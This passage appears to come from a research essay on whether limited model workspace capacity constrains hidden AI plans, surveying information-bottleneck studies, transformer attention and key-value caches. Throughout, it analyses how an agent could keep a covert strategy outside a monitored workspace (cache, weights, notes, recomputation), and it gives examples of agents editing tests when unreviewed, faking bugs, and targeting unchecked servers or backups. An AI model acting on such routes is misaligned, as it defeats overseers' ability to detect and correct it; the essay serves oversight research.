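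This makes precise the idea that a visible task leaves less room for a hidden plan. If C were 332 bits, the figure derived from counting J-lens directions, and the task needed 300 of them, a hidden plan would have 32 bits left. But the bottleneck theory does not give a value for C, so it has to come from another source. The 32-bit figure also holds only if the model does its task as well as its input allows. A model that did the task slightly worse could free more room for the plan.

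## Objections to the information-bottleneck theory and the replies

The information-bottleneck theory helps a defender of SIZE only if ordinary training compresses. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested three claims from the work of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby: that a compression phase follows the fitting phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of the three holds in general.

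### Compression and the shape of the activation function

Saxe and colleagues reran the original experiment with the original code, and the tanh networks compressed as before. They then changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output, from tanh to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, while ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so it has no upper limit. In the ReLU layers, I(X;T) rose throughout training, with no compression phase. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast under a different method of estimating information. Most current language models use relatives of ReLU that also have no upper limit.

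A model with a single hidden neuron explains the difference. Its input X follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the neuron outputs tanh(wX), and the experimenter sorts the outputs into 30 bins. When w = 0.1, the outputs cluster near zero and the binned output contains about 2.6 bits. When w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins and the binned output contains 4.9 bits. When w = 100, nearly 99 per cent of inputs produce an output in one of the two outermost bins, and the binned output contains only about 1.15 bits.

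If the weights start small and grow during training, the measured information therefore rises and then falls, as if the network had first fitted the data and then compressed it. In the ReLU version, the negative half of the inputs shares one bin, but the positive half spreads over more bins as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues tested the link between compression and generalisation in linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function. Assuming a certain amount of noise, they could calculate both the generalisation error and the information exactly. None of these networks compressed, but some generalised well and others overfitted. Tanh networks trained on only 30 per cent of the data both compressed and overfitted. Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

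Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of small batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering of the weights may make their final values hard to predict from one training run to the next, but this does not imply that the inputs are hard to infer from a layer's activity in any particular trained network.

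One of their results partly supports the original intuition. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were noise. The layer's total information about its input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones grew. Networks can evidently lose irrelevant information without a separate compression phase. But the irrelevant inputs here had no bearing on the target, unlike most of what a language model reads.

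### The reply about estimating information

Saxe and colleagues first published their paper at a conference in 2018, after a public review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected during that review that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to ReLU networks and sided with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby.

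Saxe and colleagues argue that better estimators cannot settle the dispute over compression, because the information in the linear networks they studied can be calculated exactly once the noise is specified, and these networks do not compress. It remains unclear which noise or bins to assume, since the networks themselves have neither.

Some later work supports the theory's defenders. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) replaced fixed bins with estimators that adapt to the network's activity. They found compression even with activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends, although the amount varied widely between networks that differed only in their starting weights. Penalising large weights increased compression, but only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.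 In *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, Darlow and Storkey (2020) trained separate models to decode a layer's contents instead of using bins, and reported compression in a modern image network with ReLU-type units.

To remove measurement error entirely, Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations had only 8 bits of precision, so each neuron could take 256 values and the bins were part of the computation. They could then calculate the information exactly on the original task, which had 4,096 input patterns. The output layer compressed in both kinds of network. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh networks compressed, and none did in the ReLU networks. Binning alone therefore explains neither the original finding nor the objection to it.

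Their experiments with handwritten digits are more relevant to hidden plans. A network whose narrowest layer had two neurons compressed its input slightly and reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95 per cent, and the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training. Even at 8 bits per neuron, every image produced its own pattern of activity, so these layers lost nothing that distinguished one image from another.

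Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, tabulated 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five did not, and nine gave mixed results. One of the five came from Shwartz-Ziv himself, working with Alemi on infinitely wide networks. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it.

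### What the bins measure

A deeper problem is that I(X;T), the horizontal axis of the information plane, may be unable to change. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018), Amjad and Geiger proved that I(X;T) is infinite for tanh and many other common activation functions if the input is continuous and the network adds no noise, because noiseless real numbers can store unlimited detail.

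Restricting the input to a finite set of examples makes I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations, finite but usually constant. Almost any choice of weights gives different inputs different activations, so each example can be identified exactly from its activations. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;T) would stay at 12 bits throughout training. When a plotted estimate of I(X;T) falls, it is because the activations occupy fewer of the bins used to compute the estimate.

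Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally large classes. If each point has its own bin, the estimate is 9 bits. If each class occupies a single bin of its own, the estimate is 2 bits, and if all 512 points share a bin, it is zero. Shrinking the points towards the origin could lower the estimate from 9 bits to zero, even though a later layer could multiply the activations back up and recover every difference.

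Saxe and colleagues make the same point with a family of linear networks that produce the same outputs from the same inputs but differ in measured information. For instance, halving one layer's activity and doubling the weights applied to it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the activity now fills fewer bins.

One remedy is to make noise part of the computation, as Goldfeld and colleagues did in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The information is then finite and depends on what the network has learned. They observed compression in some of these noisy networks and traced it to clustering. As training moves the activations for similar inputs closer together, the noise makes them harder to tell apart. Geiger concludes that binned estimates mostly detect this kind of geometric change and are still useful for describing it.

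A hidden plan could rely on differences within a cluster only if the model can use them. Suppose a neuron's output differs by 0.001 depending on which of two administrators is on duty. A bin in the original experiment is about 0.07 wide, so the estimate would usually treat the two cases as the same. A later layer could still tell them apart if the network computed with enough precision. If the network added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at that point, the difference would be almost useless.

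### When the input determines the label

In many classification tasks, the input leaves no doubt about the correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the trade-off between compression and prediction then largely disappears. A summary can never contain more information about the label than about the input, nor more than the entropy of the label. When the input determines the label, the best summaries reach these limits:

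I(T;Y) = min( I(X;T), H(Y) )

The trade-off curve is a straight diagonal line that turns flat at H(Y), the entropy of the label. For ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. A summary that gives the correct digit in a random 60 per cent of cases and is blank otherwise contains 2 bits of information about the image and 2 bits about the digit. This puts it exactly on the optimal curve, although leaving out the answer 40 per cent of the time is not an interesting compromise.

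The usual way of tracing the curve, minimizing I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) for different values of β, also fails. On the diagonal, this expression equals (1 − β) I(X;T). Its minimum is at the empty summary if β is less than 1, and at the corner, where the summary contains the complete label and nothing else, if β is greater than 1. At β = 1 every point on the diagonal ties, so no value of β singles out a point in between.

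This also undermines the idea that each successive layer strikes a different compromise between compression and prediction. Every layer of an accurate classifier must contain nearly all the information about the label, or the later layers could not produce it. Deeper layers can discard more irrelevant detail, but they can lose very little of the information needed to predict the label.

This objection applies less to language models because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. But Kolchinsky and colleagues show that approximate versions of the same problems arise when the input almost determines the label, as it does when a model copies a passage or completes a sum. The objection shows only that a position on the optimal curve can mean very little, not that networks keep irrelevant detail.

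### What a finite sample can establish

A safety case based on compression would have to establish an upper bound on the information a layer contains. Researchers usually estimate this quantity from samples, and many of their methods maximize a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such lower bounds cannot be large, whatever the true value is.

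Their theorem covers any method that takes N samples and returns a number B. The method must be reliable for every possible distribution, meaning that B is below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96 per cent

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

The result is in nats, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. The method will almost never guarantee more than 34 bits with 10,000 samples, or more than 47 bits with a million. Certifying that a layer contained 1,000 bits would require about 10¹⁴⁹ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

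The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose someone draws 10,000 items from an unknown source and none repeats. A source that picks evenly from a billion items, which has an entropy of only 30 bits, would produce such a sample about 95 per cent of the time. A source with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely items would also produce 10,000 different ones. A method that must be correct for both sources cannot give a figure much above 30 bits for either, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy.

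McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information was 153 bits, using 128 samples per training step. The estimators based on lower bounds returned between 7 and 89 bits, and the higher estimates were unstable. A method that subtracts one estimated entropy from another returned 150 bits, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true value.

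If a lower-bound method gives an estimate of 30 bits for a layer, the layer might contain 35 bits or 4,000, so a low estimate is weak evidence that information is absent.

Estimating entropy by simple counting has a similar ceiling. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger tested this method on random binary strings with known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at around eight digits and levelled off near 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the sample size. They calculate that 10,000 images are enough to estimate reliably only for layers of up to about ten binary neurons.

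They make the same criticism of the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues. Eight neurons with 8 bits each have so many possible states that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. This matters for the handwritten digits, which are sampled from a much larger population of possible images, but less for the original artificial task, where the 4,096 patterns are the whole population and the calculation is exact.

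Upper bounds on entropy are easier to obtain. If a model is trained to predict a layer's activations, its average surprisal will be at least as large as their entropy. In a layer with finitely many possible states, the information about the input cannot exceed that entropy. A safety case needs this kind of bound, and a code that looks like random noise would not defeat it, because unpredictable activity raises the bound. But the bound would count all the layer's ordinary content along with any plan. It would also hold only on average over the inputs sampled, so a plan that rarely appeared would barely affect it.

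### Later evidence for compression

The objections leave open whether large networks compress in some weaker sense, and several later results suggest that they do. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* strengthened the case for the theory's claim about generalisation. Its bounds on generalisation error depend on how much unnecessary information the hidden layers contain, not on the number of weights. In many of its experiments, networks with less unnecessary information generalised better.

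In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) built on the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. They compressed the high-dimensional data before estimating the information, which let them analyse an image network of nearly realistic size. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), others have found both phases in VGG16, a standard image network, and compression in ReLU networks whose input contained irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory in terms of synergy, the information that several inputs provide only in combination, and reports compression phases in ReLU networks under this reformulation.

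Nothnagel and Geiger studied only layers small enough to measure reliably. They trained 375 networks with binary neurons on four datasets. In a large majority of the experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25 per cent below its peak. In one network that read handwritten digits, the last hidden layer had been reduced to little more than ten patterns, one for each digit.

But compression did not reliably help these networks. The researchers compared the final amount of information in a layer with the network's accuracy for 19 combinations of task, design and layer. More compressed layers went with significantly higher accuracy in four cases and significantly lower accuracy in twelve, though two of the twelve involved layers too wide for a reliable estimate. A layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming less useful.

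The most direct evidence about language models comes from Conklin and colleagues, who followed the OLMo2 models through training. The versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights first gained information about the text to come, then lost information about the preceding text. The version with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but did not compress meaningfully afterwards. Across 47 finished models from several families, those closer to optimal compression tended to score better on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

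The method behind these results gives only a coarse view of the activations. It ignores the length of each activation vector, compares its direction with a set of random directions, and measures how evenly the activations spread over them. For most results, the "input" was only the current token, and it was never more than four tokens. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their entropy estimate allows comparison between models on the same data, not that it measures the true entropy. Their "optimal" line is the diagonal on which all the information kept about the input is also information about the output, not the exact trade-off curve for language.

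A language model could move towards that line and still hold a plan based on something it read twenty pages earlier. The structure of transformers also tends to make them compress less than other networks. *What do your logits know?* points out that connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged tend to inhibit compression, and that even late layers contain very rich information.

### Why a useful plan would survive compression

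Even if all these doubts were wrong and training produced a perfect bottleneck, the bottleneck would remove only information that does not help with the training objective, and a covert plan can help with that objective.

The bottleneck formula makes this precise. Let T be the rest of a model's summary and S some further item that it might keep, such as a fact on which a covert strategy depends. Keeping S adds I(X;S|T) bits about the input and I(S;Y|T) bits about the target, where the bar means "beyond what T already provides". The optimal summary includes S whenever

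β I(S;Y|T) > I(X;S|T)

This condition does not depend on whether S is used honestly. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests. In half of its training tasks, a reviewer reads the code and only a genuine repair earns the reward. In the other half, nobody reads the code, and editing the test is the surest way to get the reward. The agent can tell which case it is in from cues in its instructions. If Y is the course of action that gets rewarded, whether a reviewer is present is one bit of information about the input and also one bit about Y. An optimal bottleneck keeps that bit for any β above 1, and would discard irrelevant details, such as a customer's name, first.

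Training can change which information a model keeps without making it keep much more in total. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information models represent about which of two answers people prefer. In two model families, later training to follow instructions could increase this information while barely changing the overall complexity of the representations. Across the 47 models, the amount of preference information had a correlation of 0.76 with test scores and predicted them better than closeness to optimal compression did. Information about preferences is harmless, but training could lead a model to keep any other information that affects reward in the same way.

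Compression is more promising against plans that never influenced a reward, such as a scheme to be carried out only after training. A perfect bottleneck would discard details useful only for this scheme. However, no one has shown that ordinary training compresses that thoroughly, and most of the information such a scheme requires is also useful for other tasks. An agent that maintains servers needs to know about passwords, logs and working hours to do its job, and it could use that knowledge to form a plan when an opportunity arose.

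An engineer could add an explicit penalty on information and strengthen it until covert strategies were no longer worthwhile. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that such a penalty may also remove information needed to predict the next token. The penalty removes the information that contributes least per bit, and a simple deception that earns a large reward contributes a lot per bit. In the example with the reviewer, the bit about being watched contributes as much as any bit can. To remove it, the engineer would have to lower β to 1 or less, at which point the agent would have no reason to keep any information about its task either.

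## The residual stream and attention: where a transformer keeps information

NO OTHER STORE is the premise that a model cannot keep a plan outside its workspace between uses. This premise depends on how the rest of the network is connected, so it can be false even if the workspace is tiny. The nearest place outside the workspace where a model could store a plan is the rest of the residual stream.

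### How information survives from layer to layer

In a simple network, each layer replaces the output of the layer before it, so information survives only if every layer copies it. A transformer layer adds its output to what is already there:

x_ℓ+1 = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream vector that enters layer ℓ, and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is what the layer computes from it. The path that carries x_ℓ past the layer unchanged is called a skip connection. If layer 5 adds 3.0 along some direction and layers 6 to 29 add nothing along it, that 3.0 is still present in the input to layer 30.

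*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Any layer can use it to send information to any later layer, but the stream does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate sets of directions without interfering with each other.

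Information written to the residual stream stays there until another layer deletes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, perhaps because space is scarce. Each layer typically contains four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer network, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons above that might read their output.

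Layers also use parts of the stream as dedicated channels. *Talking Heads* reports that two language models write features into small sets of directions, which later layers read. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one of these sets spans only three dimensions. Such a channel would suit a well-practised plan that a fixed circuit carries out, though nobody has found a plan in one.

Some information outside the workspace is also hard for a model to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites a finding by Bogdan and Lindsey that models use one format to represent the name and traits of the person a text is currently about, and another for people mentioned earlier. A model can use only the first format to answer direct questions.

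The residual stream alone cannot carry a plan from one token to the next. Each new position starts with a vector that contains little more than the latest token, and any other information from earlier positions has to come through attention.

### What attention can reach

For every position, an attention head computes a key, a value and a query from the residual stream. The key works like a label and the value like the contents of a folder. The head compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions so far and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then writes a weighted average of the values into the current position's residual stream:

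output_i = W_O Σ A_ij W_V x_j, summed over all j ≤ i

A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices. If one earlier position gets a weight of 0.98, the head copies its value almost unchanged, whether it is 5 or 50,000 tokens back.

The table shows what each vector depends on when a two-layer network processes a three-token text. The x's are the starting vectors, the a's are the residual stream after layer 1, and the b's are the residual stream after layer 2.

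| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | b₁ ← a₁ | b₂ ← a₁, a₂ | b₃ ← a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| After layer 1 | a₁ ← x₁ | a₂ ← x₁, x₂ | a₃ ← x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Start | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |

Suppose b₃ needs a fact from the first token. The fact can arrive through a₃, the vector directly below, but also through a₁ or a₂. Limiting a₃ to 332 bits leaves the other two routes open. The data processing inequality gives

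I(x₁;b₃) ≤ I(x₁; a₁, a₂, a₃)

It does not guarantee that I(x₁;b₃) is at most I(x₁;a₃).

The information-bottleneck theory assumes a chain in which each summary depends only on the one before it. In a transformer, only whole rows of the table form such a chain, and each row gains a vector with every token. Even if each position could hold only the 332 bits estimated for the J-space, a row of 100,000 positions could hold 33 million bits.

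A single vector is a bottleneck only for the prediction made from it. The model predicts the token after token 3 from b₃ alone, but when it processes that token, it can read a₁, a₂ and a₃ again, including any information that b₃ left out.

Attention is also why almost any detail can be relevant when a language model trains. Later positions can read a₁, so training adjusts a₁ to help predict all the text that follows, not just the second token.

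Attention can retrieve information that appears nowhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. They added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" only at the tokens of the user's message. The model usually named the word where the answer belonged in its reply, and only attention could have carried the information there. Because the concept was a single word, the experiment shows that attention can carry such information but doesn't measure how much it can carry.

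Attention also helps fill the workspace in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the small group of heads that copy J-space content between positions. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the J-lens readout stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads.

They point out that, because of attention, the workspace does not have to maintain its contents from token to token. The workspace at each position is limited, they write, "but its access to the past is not". If an agent's secret plan disappears from the workspace at every change of topic, the agent could recover it from earlier positions, but only at layers above the one that produced the stored result.

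### How large the store is

The key-value cache keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions. We can calculate its size for Llama-3.1-8B, the open model that could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. It has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At 16 bits per number, the sizes are

one residual vector: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

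cache per token: 32 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits

| Store | Size in bits | Multiple of the 332-bit workspace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One residual vector | 65,536 | about 200 |
| Cache for one token | 1.05 million | about 3,200 |
| Cache for 100,000 tokens | 105 billion | about 316 million |

The 332 bits come from a Claude model of a different size, so the multiples are only a rough guide.

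These figures also overstate how much information the cache contains. Given the weights, the text determines every number in the cache, so the cache cannot contain more information than the text. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token contains at most 17 bits, and 100,000 tokens contain at most 1.7 million. Ordinary prose contains much less. The books in the compression experiments came to about 3 bits per token, and at that rate 100,000 tokens would contain roughly 310,000 bits. That is still more than 900 times the workspace estimate.

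This also means that a model cannot make a secret random choice during a forward pass. Randomness enters when the program picks a token, which then becomes part of the visible text. Any plan in the cache is therefore computed from the text and the model's weights. Someone who has both can recompute the entire cache, though they may not be able to interpret it.

The cache lets a model reuse earlier work. Suppose an agent reads a long maintenance log and works out which server nobody checks at weekends. The log already implied the answer, so working it out adds no information in Shannon's sense. But the model can look up the answer at a later position without repeating the reasoning, so the cache adds usable information.

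### Can different texts produce the same vector?

If a model lost information as it read, some different texts would end in the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens if the network computes with exact real numbers. Their theorem concerns the last token's vector in the final layer, which they call r. For two different prompts s and s′ and weights θ, they consider the squared distance

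h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

The components of a typical transformer are smooth enough that h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. A single example of weights that separate the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts first differ before the last token, weights that make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first difference provide such an example. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Gradient descent preserves this property because its steps cannot collapse a region of weights with volume into a set with none.

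Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models, counting two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

They then built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its vectors. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. However, it needs the vectors from every position in a layer. In principle, the prompt can be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave an efficient method for this to future work.

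The theorem cannot hold for long texts on a real computer. A vector of 65,536 bits can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, and there are more possible texts than that once the texts are longer than about 3,900 tokens. Some of those texts must share a vector, though a search through 100,000 prompts is unlikely to find two that do. Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding as an exception to their theorem, but they found no shared vectors when they rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits.

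*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) defines a model as invertible if someone can find a way to reverse it in practice. By that standard, language models are invertible as long as the inputs are language. If arbitrary inputs are allowed, a search can find one that gives nearly the same output as the original input but looks nothing like it.

Together, these results suggest that a transformer rearranges the information in a prompt of moderate length without losing it. But the model can't necessarily use all of that information. For example, if the vectors for two prompts differ by only 0.001, the difference may be too small for the next layer to use.

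### The dip in the middle layers

Other researchers have measured how spread out a model's vectors are at each layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a measure called matrix-based entropy. They find the main directions along which the vectors of a prompt extend and calculate each direction's share p_j of the total squared length. In its simplest form, the measure is

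H = −Σ p_j log p_j

It is high if the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low if a few directions dominate.

In Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next token, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger models. BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, showed little of this dip. A model that predicts images patch by patch did show it, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to learning to predict what comes next and interpret it as an information bottleneck.

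*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports a simpler cause. In the middle layers, the vector at the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grows enormously, often to thousands of times its earlier length. A vector that long dominates the entropy measure. For example, ten perpendicular vectors of equal length have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If one becomes a thousand times longer, the entropy falls to about 0.0002 bits, even though the other nine are unchanged.

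They tested this explanation by preventing the first vector from growing. In Llama 3 8B, they removed one component's contribution to that vector in the first layer, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models the vector grows in several stages, and they had to block every stage to eliminate the dip in entropy.

The dip is therefore mostly a rearrangement. The later rise also supports this, because each row of vectors depends only on the row below, so information that had disappeared in the middle could not come back. Some information may still be lost in these layers, but this measure cannot establish that.

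The oversized vector also affects attention. In the middle layers of many models, most heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so these heads add little to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that positions exchange much less information there than in the early layers. But the share of attention given to the first token varies with the prompt, and a head that is idle on most prompts can become active on particular ones. A low average exchange in the layers where the workspace operates therefore does not limit what attention could retrieve from earlier positions for use in a plan.

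### Loss at one position and loss in training

Cho and colleagues offer better evidence of loss. They inferred a fixed bandwidth per layer from their entropy estimates for single positions, and they suggest that the model discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. They add that newer information may overwrite parts of older information, which could help explain why models sometimes overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

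If the estimates are right, a single vector loses information about a long text, but the model can still get that information from the vectors at earlier positions, which remain in the cache. Cho and colleagues also found that deeper layers have higher entropy and level off later. Entropy could not increase this way in a simple chain of layers, but it can at a single position in a transformer because attention keeps bringing in information from other positions.

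Conklin and colleagues describe training as lossy compression, like saving a recording as an MP3. They measured the overall trend in the OLMo2 models and also examined which information remains. Most of the information they could measure was about the current token and the three before it. In larger models, a smaller share was about the current token and a larger share was about its context. Models with more information about context tended to do better on standard tests.

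Their estimate also falls when vectors for different inputs point in more similar directions. According to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the vectors stay distinct throughout training, so in exact arithmetic the decline must reflect a rearrangement of the vectors, not a loss of information. Information is lost in practice if later layers can no longer distinguish the vectors, but the estimate does not test this. The estimate also measures each position's vector separately, so it cannot detect when a detail missing from one position is still available at another.

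### Weights, text and notes

A plan can also exist outside the activations, in the model's weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights stores 128 billion bits. The weights do not change while the model is in use, so they cannot store a plan it forms during that time. But they can store goals, habits and whole strategies learned in training, which the model can use whenever they are relevant.

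Gurnee and colleagues showed this with a harmless disposition. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on ethical principles when a user interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After the training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything, and removing these and related words raised the score to 0.22. Training had stored a disposition in the weights, and the model loaded it into its workspace when it became relevant.

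Training could store a harmful disposition in the same way, and the J-lens might reveal it when the model loads it into the workspace. When the researchers trained a model to write malicious code, its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick" even on ordinary prompts. The J-lens would miss a disposition that never passes through the workspace.

The text in the context also stores information. An agent with a company's network manual in its context does not need to memorise the network's layout. It can keep the idea of disabling the backups in mind and look up each command when it needs it. An overseer can also read the manual, but cannot tell from it what the agent intends to do.

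Many agents can also save files or leave messages for other agents. These notes can outlast the conversation and have no fixed size limit. The argument from limited capacity predicts that agents will write plans down in such notes, but this helps an overseer only if they find the notes and recognise what they are for. For example, a list of servers and maintenance times might belong to a covert plan or to the agent's assigned task.

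NO OTHER STORE is therefore false for ordinary transformers. A defender could replace it with the narrower premise that whatever a model retrieves must fit into the workspace of the position that uses it. In the earlier illustration, where the workspace holds 200 bits and the strategy takes 1,000, the model could keep the strategy in the cache and consult it in five parts. The limit would then apply to how much of a plan the model can consider at once, and the whole plan could be far larger.

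## The hidden plan: how much information a strategy needs

NEED, the last of the four premises, is that a dangerous strategy requires a model to consider more than C bits at once. Whether this is true depends on how many bits a strategy takes, which depends on what the model already knows.

### Describing a plan to a model that knows a lot

A recipe for an omelette takes half a page for somebody who has never cooked, but one word for a chef. An efficient code works the same way and gives short descriptions to whatever its user already expects. The shortest description of a plan has about

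length = −log₂ p(plan)

bits, where p(plan) is the plan's probability given the model's weights and the text it has read, before it has settled on anything.

Picking one of 1,000 equally familiar strategies therefore takes about 10 bits. If the model has learned whole routines from accounts of past frauds, picking one with 200 steps takes no more bits than picking one with five. A strategy that the model would choose half the time anyway takes only 1 bit.

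Contingencies also take little information to specify, as long as the model is familiar with them. "Act differently when condition X holds" requires a pointer to the condition and a pointer to the other course of action. With 1,000 familiar options for each, the rule takes 20 bits. If the workspace holds about 332 bits, sixteen arbitrary rules of this kind would fit.

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, define a quantity called information-to-go along the same lines. It is the number of bits needed to specify an agent's future actions, and the world's responses to them, relative to a prior expectation:

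information-to-go = E[ log₂ ( p(future | present) / p̂(future) ) ]

Here p is the actual probability of a course of events, and p̂ is the probability someone would have assigned to it beforehand. Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions on her way to work, and a stranger considers both exits at each junction equally likely. Describing her route to the stranger takes 20 bits. Her husband knows the route, so for him p̂ matches p, and the information-to-go is zero.

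Language models seem to pack familiar combinations into single concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the J-space, the model used the concept "doubled" instead of keeping the multiplication sign and the 2 as separate items. When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the answer changed from 49 to 70.

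The length of a written plan is a poor measure of NEED. At 3 bits per token, a 300-token plan contains about 900 bits, but some of those bits only determine the wording, and a model that knows similar plans needs far fewer. To show that a strategy exceeds C, an overseer would have to show that the model has no shorter description of it, which is difficult as long as nobody can list what the weights contain.

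### Working the plan out again at every step

A model may not even need to carry a pointer forward. If its weights and the text determine the plan, any position with access to the text can, in principle, recompute the plan. Similarly, a chess player who returns from a break can look at the board and find the same attack again without remembering it.

Tishby and Polani analyse an agent that has no memory and chooses each action from the current state of the world. They remark that one can count the environment as part of an agent's memory unless one wants to measure the two separately. An agent on a company's servers could use its environment this way. An account it created yesterday would still exist today, and the account and the agent's instructions together may be enough for the agent to work out its next step.

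This method is fragile when several strategies are about equally attractive, because the text changes with every token and a small change might make the model switch strategies. A model that arrived at the same strategy with a probability of 99 per cent at each of 100 independent decisions would stick to it throughout only 37 per cent of the time. The risk falls once the model has acted, because its first steps make the strategy they belong to more attractive than the others. The derivation also has to fit into the available layers, which limits the number of steps rather than the number of bits.

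Even a model that works everything out again has to keep the variables it is combining at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues observed this in Opus 4.5 with the same sum. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the last few layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 gave the answer 70, while replacing 21 with 63 gave 133. The model applied to each number whatever operation came next. (Swapping the 4 or the 17 had practically no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space.)

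A long calculation therefore needs enough room for the step that uses the most information, not for all its steps together. Suppose an agent wants to find the least protected of 1,000 servers. It can go through the list and remember only the least protected server so far, which takes 10 bits to identify, plus a few more to record how well protected it is. The whole search uses a great deal of information, but at any moment the agent needs only the current server and the best candidate so far.

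### The fewest bits for a given reward

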